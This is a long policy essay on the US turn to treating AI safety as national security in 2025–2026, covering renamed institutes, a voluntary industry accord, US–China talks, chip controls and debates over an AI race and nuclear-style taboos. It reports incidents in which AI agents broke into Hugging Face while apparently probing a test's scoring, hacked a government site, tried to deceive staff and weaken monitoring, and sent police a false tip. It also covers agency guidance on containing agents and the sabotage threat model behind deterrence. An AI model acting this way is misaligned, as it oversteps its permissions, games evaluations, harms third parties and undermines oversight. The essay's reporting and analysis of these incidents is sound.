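Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, which ended the duty to report safety tests. Three weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. On 14 February the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the US Commerce Department turned NIST's AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

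Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, said the institute would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute formed a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. But its chairman, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start, and its later work partly supports him. It kept working on loss of control under its new name, and in July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend.

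The American change went further. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. His department told the new centre to assess foreign AI systems and to look at "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. That September the centre published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. It reported that agents built on one of them were on average twelve times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

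American policy still addressed loss of control, but officials now treated it mainly as a question of reliability. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, partly because the armed forces could not depend on unpredictable ones. It also recommended that NIST include AI in the government's incident response procedures. These recommendations put no duties on companies. Safety advocates had not asked for the new names. Officials in Washington, at least, chose them to distance the work from the safety campaign, but they continued much of the work.

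### Government tests and the Hugging Face break-in

In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system that would let the government examine the most advanced models before companies released them. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes this as seemingly a reaction to the models' cybersecurity risks. If so, the administration acted because of what the models could do, though it had shown little patience with the people warning about them.

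Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

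The incident gave safety advocates an example of something officials had found easy to dismiss as speculation. No foreign government or criminal was behind it, and OpenAI had not wanted it to happen. It also fell within the duties of agencies that deal with hacking.

*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, by another law firm, Baker Botts (2026), links the incident to growing pressure from some federal agencies, including an investigation of AI companies by the consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). But Axios reported that the FTC began investigating before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, so the incident may have made the investigation more aggressive but cannot have started it.

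On 16 October, NIST's centre, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the agency responsible for protecting civilian networks published ten practices for companies whose AI agents act without instruction during training or testing. The steps include watching for unexpected activity, confirming that agents are contained before they resume work, and notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The agencies also urged developers to limit agents' access to networks and put monitoring systems out of the agents' reach, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

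This guidance is the best evidence that American security agencies have taken up loss of control, because it concerns agents that break their operators' rules rather than people who misuse them. Its ten practices are all voluntary. Official interest in the problem predates the July break-in, which happened during testing. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a meeting of more than 400 participants on 14 May that discussed harm from unintended actions as well as attacks, and NIST traces this work to the 2025 Action Plan. The break-in probably made the subject urgent for people who were already working on it, much as a policy window favours proposals that somebody has already prepared.

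### The companies ask for a slower pace

In September 2026, people argued publicly about whether to slow AI development. A researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about existential risk that spread widely online, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) recount in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Employees of AI companies also made their case in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He asked for outside evaluators to work inside the companies, for the industry to coordinate on how fast it advances, and for international cooperation. These proposals were much less restrictive than the ban on superintelligence that some campaigners want.

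Anthropic promised to admit the evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Later that month, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after further incidents. On 23 September, Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers of AI, according to the Associated Press. A briefing creates no obligations, but few campaigners in the earlier cases got such a hearing. The atomic scientists of 1945, for example, had to lobby Congress and write a bestseller to make their case.

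Amodei and Altman could get this hearing because they run companies that build the technology, which also gives them a stake in how it is regulated. Anthropic and OpenAI are among the leaders and could benefit if everyone slowed down together. Safety rules may also cost smaller competitors more. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has warned that companies could use safety concerns to obtain regulations that work as a "moat" against competition. Calling a product dangerous can also promote it, because it implies to customers and investors that the product is powerful.

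Self-interest does not explain everything the companies did. OpenAI's pause delayed its own products. When Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public, it warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in such filings, but this warning seems unlikely to attract buyers. Still, the historian Benjamin Wilson complained that Cold War arms-control scientists warned about weapons while also earning money developing them, and his complaint applies more directly to the AI companies than it did to most of those scientists.

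The government showed little sympathy for the warnings. Trump called them a "hoax" in September, and Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two AI safety bills through the Senate. On 26 September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Supporters of this position argue that a slowdown would give China the lead, and that this danger is more certain than that of losing control of AI.

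### An accord without enforcement

On 29 September Trump nevertheless signed a one-page safety agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which had merged with his AI company, xAI. The companies agreed to monitor their models, during both training and use, for dangers including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to prevent the models from gaining access to computer systems in unintended ways. Each company also agreed to have an internal team check that this monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and make an independent committee of its board responsible for ensuring that the company fixes any problems.

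The promise about unintended access matches almost exactly what went wrong at Hugging Face, so recent events evidently influenced the text. But the accord has no enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts points out, and applies only to its signatories. Trump called it "morally binding". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance presented it as proof that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them. Crowell & Moring's lawyers thought the White House had moved away from its June approach, when it at least wanted to examine models itself.

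The same day, Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed. NIST's centre therefore got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Safety researchers had long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that people might be unable to control. Trump's order applied the term to all AI to convey the technology's promise.

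On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump chose Clayton, who oversees all American intelligence agencies, to lead it. The vice chairs are Ferguson, a senior Pentagon technology official and the head of the government's personnel office. Clayton is a corporate lawyer and former financial regulator, not an AI specialist. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* interprets the choice as giving the policy a strong national security focus.

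Clayton described the danger mainly as falling behind. "The risk of not being first is high," he told *The Wall Street Journal*, adding that being first would help the United States deal with the other risks. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) notes that the Force will also review how agencies learn of hacks and other failures involving AI. Neither Trump nor Clayton credited the people who had been warning about such failures. The warnings may still have had an effect, since Eisenhower's officials also disparaged the opinion that constrained them. Historians know this from secret minutes, and no comparable records from 2026 are public.

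The Force has produced little so far. It first met in late October to discuss how existing laws, including liability law, could apply to AI companies. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities, promised within 120 days, is due around the start of February 2027. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, writes that Clayton may let the industry form an organisation to regulate itself.

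CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), citing a White House statement, reports that members of the Force met the companies on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed to have an internal team and an outside auditor in place by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January. The dates will make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but the White House announced no penalty for failing to do so.

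### Talks with Beijing

Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in Washington in September to discuss AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" and the Chinese wrote "AI". The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. Like the hotline, it commits both sides to little, since it doesn't restrict what they build.

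Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, explained the American aims on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to keep "human judgment firmly in command", The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Safety advocates had been asking for both since at least 2023. Bessent justified both as ways to reduce shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding" while competing as hard as before.

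The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both his remarks and the account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, that Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described is much broader, but an interview is a weak basis for a military commitment, and Xinhua's wording is vaguer.

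The summit otherwise produced warm words but no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Both sides promised more cooperation on AI, only days after Washington had tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips. Trump was willing to exchange warnings with China, but on the day of the summit he told a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

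### Chips, Congress and the defence bill

The binding rules the government issued that autumn were about China. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting access to restricted chips abroad. A week later it blacklisted seven Southeast Asian companies, including Megaspeed, a large customer of the American chipmaker Nvidia accused of helping restricted chips reach China. Many safety advocates favour chip controls, as does Anthropic, but these measures came after a scandal. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a *New York Times* report that American intelligence officials regarded a former Megaspeed executive close to Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, as a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless.

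In December 2025, months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the administration to let the company sell a powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. The security and safety arguments for keeping such chips from China did not prevent these approvals.

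Congress may now add stricter chip controls to the National Defense Authorization Act, the law that sets defence policy each year. The full House and the Senate's armed services committee had each approved their own version by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Lau and colleagues report that one proposed addition would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. The leaders of both parties in the House support adding chip restrictions.

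Congress had not agreed on a final bill by 1 December, mainly for reasons other than AI. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) points to disputes over total defence spending and over military action against Iran.

Bills aimed at the AI companies themselves have moved more slowly. In October Anthropic sent a few congressional offices a confidential draft bill, which *Politico* obtained. Under the draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess advanced models and report imminent dangers within 72 hours. The department could ask a court to block a model only if it created a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a system escaping its developer's control, so the draft gave loss of control the same legal standing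 as misuse.

Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws, including a 2025 California law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. California uses similar figures to define a catastrophic risk but does not require the danger to be imminent. The draft did, and the government could seldom have met its test. Safety advocates objected that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said the draft could make dangerous models harder to block than they are now. Anthropic replied that it would revise the language on state laws and reconsider the thresholds.

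Meanwhile the incidents continued. In October OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked an Australian government website, and that agents doing internal coding work had tried to deceive staff and weaken the company's monitoring. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had tried to apply for visas on a State Department website and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The companies reported these incidents themselves, so outsiders don't know how many others there have been.

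Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in the 3 November elections, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres were a major factor in their vote. That figure includes people who worry about electricity bills or jobs, so it does not measure fear of catastrophe. More than two dozen House members from both parties have since formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and to investigate quickly when AI systems fail.

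Lori Trahan, the Democrat behind the FRONTIER Act, is reworking it to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Her version would also require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new AI with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes. The new Congress meets in January, and Trump could veto any bill it passes.

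## Does a national security framing help AI safety or harm it?

By late 2026, American security agencies had begun to deal with some of the dangers that AI safety advocates warn about. People who fear disaster from AI disagree about whether to welcome this attention. Some think governments act on a danger only when they see it as a threat to their own country. Others think a government that sees AI this way will try to get it before its rivals, and will take risks it would otherwise refuse.

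### Winning the race

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for the security framing in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, about two months after OpenAI dismissed him. In one of them, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compares a lead in superintelligence to the American lead in weapons during the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition's technology was perhaps 20 or 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and it defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 292 people. Aschenbrenner thinks AI systems doing military research could open a gap of that size within a few years, and that the leading country might even be able to destroy its rivals' nuclear weapons before they could retaliate.

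He wanted a lead partly for safety. If the United States were two years ahead of China, it could stop for six months at a dangerous point to make sure it could control its systems. With a two-month lead, it would probably press on for fear of losing. He considered a safety treaty "fanciful", because any government that took AI seriously enough to sign one would also see how much it could gain by cheating. He wanted Washington to offer China a deal only once it was clear the United States would win.

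In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the government will take charge of advanced AI development by 2027 or 2028. He argues that startups could not keep Chinese spies out and that no government would leave such a weapon to a chief executive. He calls this claim "descriptive", meaning that it will happen whether or not people like it. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* describes the plan as the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history, but Aschenbrenner expected a looser arrangement, in which AI companies would work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

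Part of the forecast has held up. Aschenbrenner expected a frightening demonstration, perhaps an AI hacking critical systems by itself, to help change the mood in Washington around 2026 or 2027. The break-in at Hugging Face was a mild version of that. But by December 2026 the companies had not merged into a national project, and Congress had not spent trillions of dollars on chips and power. The deadline has not passed yet, but Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected soon after the essays appeared that their timetable rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner also has a financial stake in the boom he predicted, because he later founded an AI investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion, according to a course page from Aalborg University.

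### Deterrence by sabotage

Aschenbrenner's plan gives other countries a reason to attack. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, that power would want to stop the project before it was finished, and he conceded that the incentives for first strikes would be "tremendous". *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) centres on this danger. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang at the time headed Scale AI, which had a large defence contract.

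Suppose one country tries to build superintelligence before anyone else, for instance by letting AI systems do AI research with hardly any human help. If it succeeds, it can dominate every other country, unless it loses control of the superintelligence, which would put everyone in danger. Its rivals lose either way, so they will want to stop the project early. They could start by spying on the project and getting insiders to sabotage it. If that failed, they could hack the power supply or cooling systems of its data centres, and as a last resort they could bomb the data centres. Large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. Since every government knows that its rivals can do this, none should think such a project worth attempting.

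Hendrycks and his co-authors call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without dooming itself. They think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, but that governments could make it more stable. Governments could make clear in advance what they would attack and how they would escalate, so that nobody mistook a small act of sabotage for the start of a war. They could also build data centres far from cities and agree on inspections. The rest of the strategy is to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and strengthen a country's own economy and armed forces. Hendrycks and his co-authors reject a crash programme of the kind Aschenbrenner predicted, because rivals would notice a huge complex in the desert and act before Americans finished it.

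A country that threatens nuclear retaliation needs to act only after an attack that everyone can see, but one that threatens sabotage has to act beforehand, based on an estimate of what its rival may soon be able to build. Sabotage of this kind is prevention in the sense of Bush's 2002 strategy, and it depends on the kind of judgment that the CIA got wrong about Iraq's aluminium tubes.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly objects that governments would find it harder to observe each other's progress than Hendrycks and his co-authors admit. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show how capable the software inside is. MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt work on superintelligence, argues in *Refining MAIM* that the plan assumes outsiders can detect some stage of progress in time to interrupt it. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage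 of AI probably won't work*, also doubts that the threats would be an effective deterrent.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into a permanent advantage. They argue that if states are going to threaten sabotage anyway, it is better to make the threats orderly. This is a good reply to people who find MAIM reckless but a weaker one to those who find it unworkable, because a state determined to sabotage a rival can still misjudge when to do it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group linked to Hendrycks's organisation, has urged policymakers to implement the strategy. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in 2026 is a much milder measure than MAIM.

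### Does the framing create the race?

Deogin (2024), in *Against Aschenbrenner*, disputes that Aschenbrenner's account of an AI race is merely "descriptive", arguing that officials who are persuaded a race is inevitable will start racing. Deogin relies on Sears's argument that great powers fail to deal with threats to humanity when they treat them as questions of national survival. By Deogin's count, Aschenbrenner mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" 6 times. He uses "existential" 7 times, but only once does he clearly mean a danger from AI to everyone.

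Counting words shows what Aschenbrenner emphasised but not how officials responded. Deogin's argument about the lead is stronger. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to get ahead and then slow down, but officials who believe the country's survival depends on being first will find it hard to stop. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb and continued after the German effort had failed. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed in a "missile gap" that favoured the Soviet Union, although the United States was ahead.

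Deogin also argues that superintelligence might cost so much that only a government acting in an emergency would pay for it, so declaring an emergency could bring it years closer. This argument has become less convincing because private investors have been willing to spend enormous sums. In January 2025, for example, Trump presented Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing for OpenAI.

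Part of Deogin's case is also nearly circular. Sears defined macrosecuritization failure to include a failure to reduce the danger, so such failures leave people in danger by definition. The claim that a national framing causes the failure does need evidence, and realists deny it.

Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, written in March 2025, a week after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, makes a similar argument but pays more attention to who gains. Leading AI companies could use close ties with the government to keep out new competitors, and companies that sell AI to the armed forces would get more business. Safety advocates could hope that Republicans who would never regulate a commercial product might agree to make a strategic one safer. Others then adopt the language of security because they expect it to prevail, which makes that more likely. Leicht also mocks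 the rush to rename safety institutes, as Britain had just done.

At the time, Leicht could point out that little securitization had happened. The Pentagon was spending only a tiny part of its budget on advanced AI, and Trump had talked about Stargate mostly in civilian terms. The Chinese government was much less involved with its AI companies than with its arms makers. This description looks dated at the end of 2026, when the head of American intelligence leads AI policy. But it is not clear that predictions caused the change. Leicht acknowledged that a shock could cause it, and officials would probably have noticed on their own what new models could do to computer networks.

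### Lower safety standards

Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that talk of a race can lead governments to accept less safe technology. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They begin with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, engineers should calculate how dangerous a technology is, while the public and its representatives decide how much danger to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit equal to the risks people normally accept in daily life, about 100 deaths a year per million people.

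Engineers still set numerical limits of this kind. On one widely used scale, a safety system in the most demanding class may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Khlaaf and West complain that AI companies have borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering without the numbers. For example, a "safety case" used to mean an argument, backed by evidence, that a system was safe enough for a particular use. AI companies apply the term to claims about a model's behavior, such as that it will not try to undermine its makers' safety measures, without stating an acceptable chance of failure.

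The supposed race with China then gives officials a reason to accept the weaker standard, because testing seems to give China time to get ahead. Khlaaf and West think the weaker standard could damage the national security it is meant to serve, since the armed forces would come to depend on unreliable systems that an enemy could tamper with. They cite a warning from the US Navy's chief information officer that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

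Khlaaf and West's argument is strongest for military systems with a specific use, where engineers can define failure. It applies less well to loss of control. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested and had not yet been given a specific use, so nobody could have certified them for one. Khlaaf and West also treat the danger that models will cause harm on their own as speculative, a position that was easier to defend in April 2025 than after July 2026. But the break-in supports their complaint that AI companies decide for themselves how much risk other people should bear.

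Some critics of weak standards accept the security framing. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) criticizes the "Regulation Sacrifice", his term for the belief that a country becomes more secure by removing safety rules so that its companies can dominate AI. He agrees that AI raises real security problems but thinks they call for stronger rules.

### Other routes to government action

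Defenders of the security framing can accept many of these criticisms and still ask what else would work. Trump's administration is unsympathetic to safety campaigners, so those who want it to act have good reason to approach defence and intelligence officials. The guidance on AI agents that the NSA helped write in October 2026 suggests that such officials will address the risk of losing control of AI.

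But that guidance was voluntary, while the binding rules issued that autumn covered chips for China. Treating AI as a national security issue has so far produced more of what China hawks want than of what safety advocates want.

Advocates can also pursue AI safety without a national security framing. California's safety law and the FRONTIER Act are both ordinary regulation. Leicht proposed a coalition of free-market conservatives, opponents of an arms race and safety advocates to keep AI under civilian control. This coalition might prevent a military project, but its free-market members would probably oppose strict safety laws too.

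### Whether there is a race with China

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the United States and China would be racing even if nobody called it a race. Pearls and Irritations' *The AI arms race is putting safety last*, an opinion piece from mid-2026, treats the race as a fact and attributes the Hugging Face break-in to putting speed first. Small Wars Journal (2026) also treats the race as real and predicts that the winner will shape the world order.

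The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge calls the arms race metaphor misleading. It argues that a few American and Chinese companies are competing for market share, and that commentators mistake this for a contest between states. It says the metaphor also harms other countries by making them think they have to choose a side. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues instead that Washington is not taking the contest seriously enough. It points out that the 2025 AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", mentions China only twice.

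American and Chinese companies compete, and Washington tries to keep the best chips from China. It is unclear whether either government is trying to reach superintelligence before the other. There is some historical support for the view that a race can exist without such talk, because Stalin ordered a crash programme to build the bomb months before the Americans presented any plan for controlling it. But by then the bomb had destroyed two cities, whereas nobody has yet built a superintelligence. Deogin points out that this could make an agreement easier than in 1946, because neither side would have to give up a weapon it already had.

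### Whether security agencies reduce the risk

Aschenbrenner would rather entrust superintelligence to the state than to a company. He says the American armed forces could already seize power if they wanted to, but laws, courts and the habit of obeying elected leaders have restrained them for centuries. Leicht fears that government involvement would turn commercial competition into military competition and make everyone move faster. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) takes a middle position. It considers what would happen if the US government took direct control of developing human-level AI, and proposes seven safety features to reduce the risks, since government control would not be enough by itself.

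The agencies' record so far is mixed. The NSA and its partners urged companies to be cautious in October 2026, but the Pentagon had earlier replaced its task force on generative AI with a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation", a phrase Khlaaf and West quote as a sign of haste. Security agencies could also create political dangers. Small Wars Journal warns that concern for national security, combined with AI that makes it easy to collect information on citizens, could push a country towards authoritarian rule. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells see this risk whenever a government successfully presents something as a security threat.

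The history of nuclear weapons supports both sides. NATO let its commanders plan on using the weapons promptly, but McNamara's Pentagon later put electronic locks on them. The comparison with AI is weak because warheads do not make plans. The armed forces had to control the people who handled the warheads, whereas an agency in charge of advanced AI would also have to control the AI.

### Whether the public can check secret evidence

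*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States might build superintelligence securely, claims that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American AI companies. This is plausible, since the companies have secrets worth stealing. But the public version is partly redacted, and people outside the intelligence agencies have no good way to test the claim.

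Leicht worries that once AI becomes a security matter, officials can dismiss outside experts by saying they have not seen the secret evidence. Khlaaf and West write that military secrecy would add to the companies' own secrecy. Even Aschenbrenner sees secrecy as a problem. He notes that Congress and the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the main officials of a similar AI project.

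Secrecy also makes it harder to tell whether anyone is inflating the threat. Sceptics think that advocates exaggerate the danger of AI, sometimes to benefit the companies that sell it. Advocates think that governments underrate the danger, and can point to the Hugging Face break-in. Each side can reason in a way that no evidence could correct. Sceptics who won't believe in a catastrophe until one happens will get their evidence too late to prevent it. An advocate who says that a model may be behaving well only to deceive its testers could be right, but the argument is much like Team B's, which treated missing evidence as a sign of danger.

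The Iraq war shows which checks were missing in 2002, though not which side is right about AI. The government kept the intelligence agencies' dissents from the public, and Congress voted before inspectors had returned to Iraq. Outsiders can test AI models that companies have released, so the parallel is closer for unreleased models and for claims about Chinese spies, which would matter most if the government ran a secret project.

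### Whether advocates keep control of the argument

Advocates may persuade officials of a danger and then dislike what the officials do about it. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from Marine Corps University Press, calls for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" that would help the free world win the race to human-level AI and avert the existential risks that would remain after it won. The people who signed the 2023 extinction statement wanted humanity to reduce those risks together, while the essay treats reducing them as part of defeating a rival.

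In Congress, talk of a race with China has often served as an argument against AI regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, quoted in Lawfare, said that the United States should beat China by innovating faster, "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". Lobbyists also cited China when they asked Congress for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* argues that the industry increasingly emphasizes China because fear of a foreign rival helps companies get the regulation they want and avoid the rest.

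The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* criticises Anthropic for merging the claim that advanced AI needs strong safety rules with the claim that the United States should keep a decisive lead over China. It calls the combination unstable. Officials who hear both claims can act on the second and ignore the first.

Earlier advocates had the same problem. Szilard helped persuade Roosevelt to look into an atomic bomb in 1939, but could not persuade the government not to use it in 1945. The neoconservatives got the war they wanted, but the government neglected the plans for a democratic Iraq that many of them cared about. The arms control experts of the 1960s did better, perhaps because they took government jobs and had already worked out the treaty terms they wanted.

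Unlike Szilard, some AI safety advocates run the companies whose technology the government wants, so they can refuse to supply it on the government's terms. But the government can penalize them for refusing. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to remove restrictions on autonomous weapons, according to TechRound's *Experts Comment*.

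## Could a taboo form around some kinds or uses of AI?

Advocates who warn a government about AI cannot control how it responds. A taboo would leave the government less choice, because it rules out an act almost regardless of the reason for it. But scholars who draw lessons for AI from nuclear history have paid more attention to treaties, inspections and deterrence than to taboos.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology and found that they address four problems: how societies handle a powerful technology in its early years, how rival states can avoid disaster, what international institutions could do, and how a country can regulate safety at home. Many discuss an AI version of the IAEA, though most of those also stress how badly the model fits. They discuss norms mainly as a fallback for military AI, where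 inspectors would struggle to check software.

Critics say that AI is too unlike the bomb for the comparison to help. Software is harder to find and count than uranium. Private companies lead the work, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology early on. AI also advances faster, and people agree less about its dangers than they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima. Hatz replies that the comparison is useful even where the two technologies differ, because scholars can borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from failures such as Baruch's plan, and discuss radical proposals more easily. The last benefit is the most doubtful, because the radical proposals of 1946 were respectable and still failed.

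### Six conditions

Tannenwald's history suggests six conditions that helped the nuclear taboo form. People put the bomb in a category of its own, anyone could tell whether a government had used one, and the public saw what it did. Governments then repeatedly chose not to use nuclear weapons, the weapons spread slowly, and weaker states could put pressure on stronger ones at the UN. We can't tell from one case which of these conditions a taboo needs, but AI lacks several of them.

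A taboo would have to cover something much narrower than "AI", which includes spam filters and drug research, and outsiders would have to be able to recognise what it forbids. Hatz cites a study of the INF Treaty by Hickey, who concludes that governments could verify limits on AI only if permitted and forbidden systems were easier to tell apart. The harm from AI is also harder to see than the harm from nuclear weapons. The break-in at Hugging Face alarmed officials but produced no images comparable to the photographs of Hiroshima.

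Restraint sets a precedent only if others notice it. The Joint Chiefs worried about the precedent of Korea because everyone knew the United States had atomic bombs and had not used them. When a company decides not to train a model, outsiders may never hear of it. AI also spreads faster than nuclear weapons. Nine countries have nuclear weapons after eighty years, but a trained model is a file that a thief can copy. The chips needed to train a model are easier to control than the file, but unlike uranium, they give off no radiation that could reveal where they are.

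Weaker states do have a forum in the UN General Assembly, whose disarmament committee has voted on autonomous weapons since 2023 (Human Rights Watch, 2024; Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024). In 2025 the committee also voted on military AI in general and on AI in nuclear command (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Another committee voted in 2026 on a resolution about the UN's role in discussions of civilian AI. The United States and the European Union objected to it (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026).

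| Committee vote | Subject | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 5 November 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 6 November 2025 | Military AI | 166 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 November 2025 | AI in nuclear command | 115 | 8 | 44 |
| 25 November 2026 | UN role in civilian AI | 79 | 57 | 47 |

These votes are not binding, but they suggest that campaigners would find more support at the UN for limits on weapons than for limits on what companies build.

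### The decision to launch nuclear weapons

A taboo on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons is the most likely to form, because it would extend an existing taboo and cost companies very little. At least five of the nine nuclear states have endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France said in 2022 that they would maintain it, and Biden and Xi agreed on it in November 2024. India told the UN on 19 October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

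The same governments would not support a resolution on the subject. The UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, note that every nuclear state voted against it or abstained. Governments that rely on deterrence may have been objecting to the opening of the text, which reaffirms that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons can guarantee that nobody uses them, so the votes do not show that these states want machines to launch their missiles.

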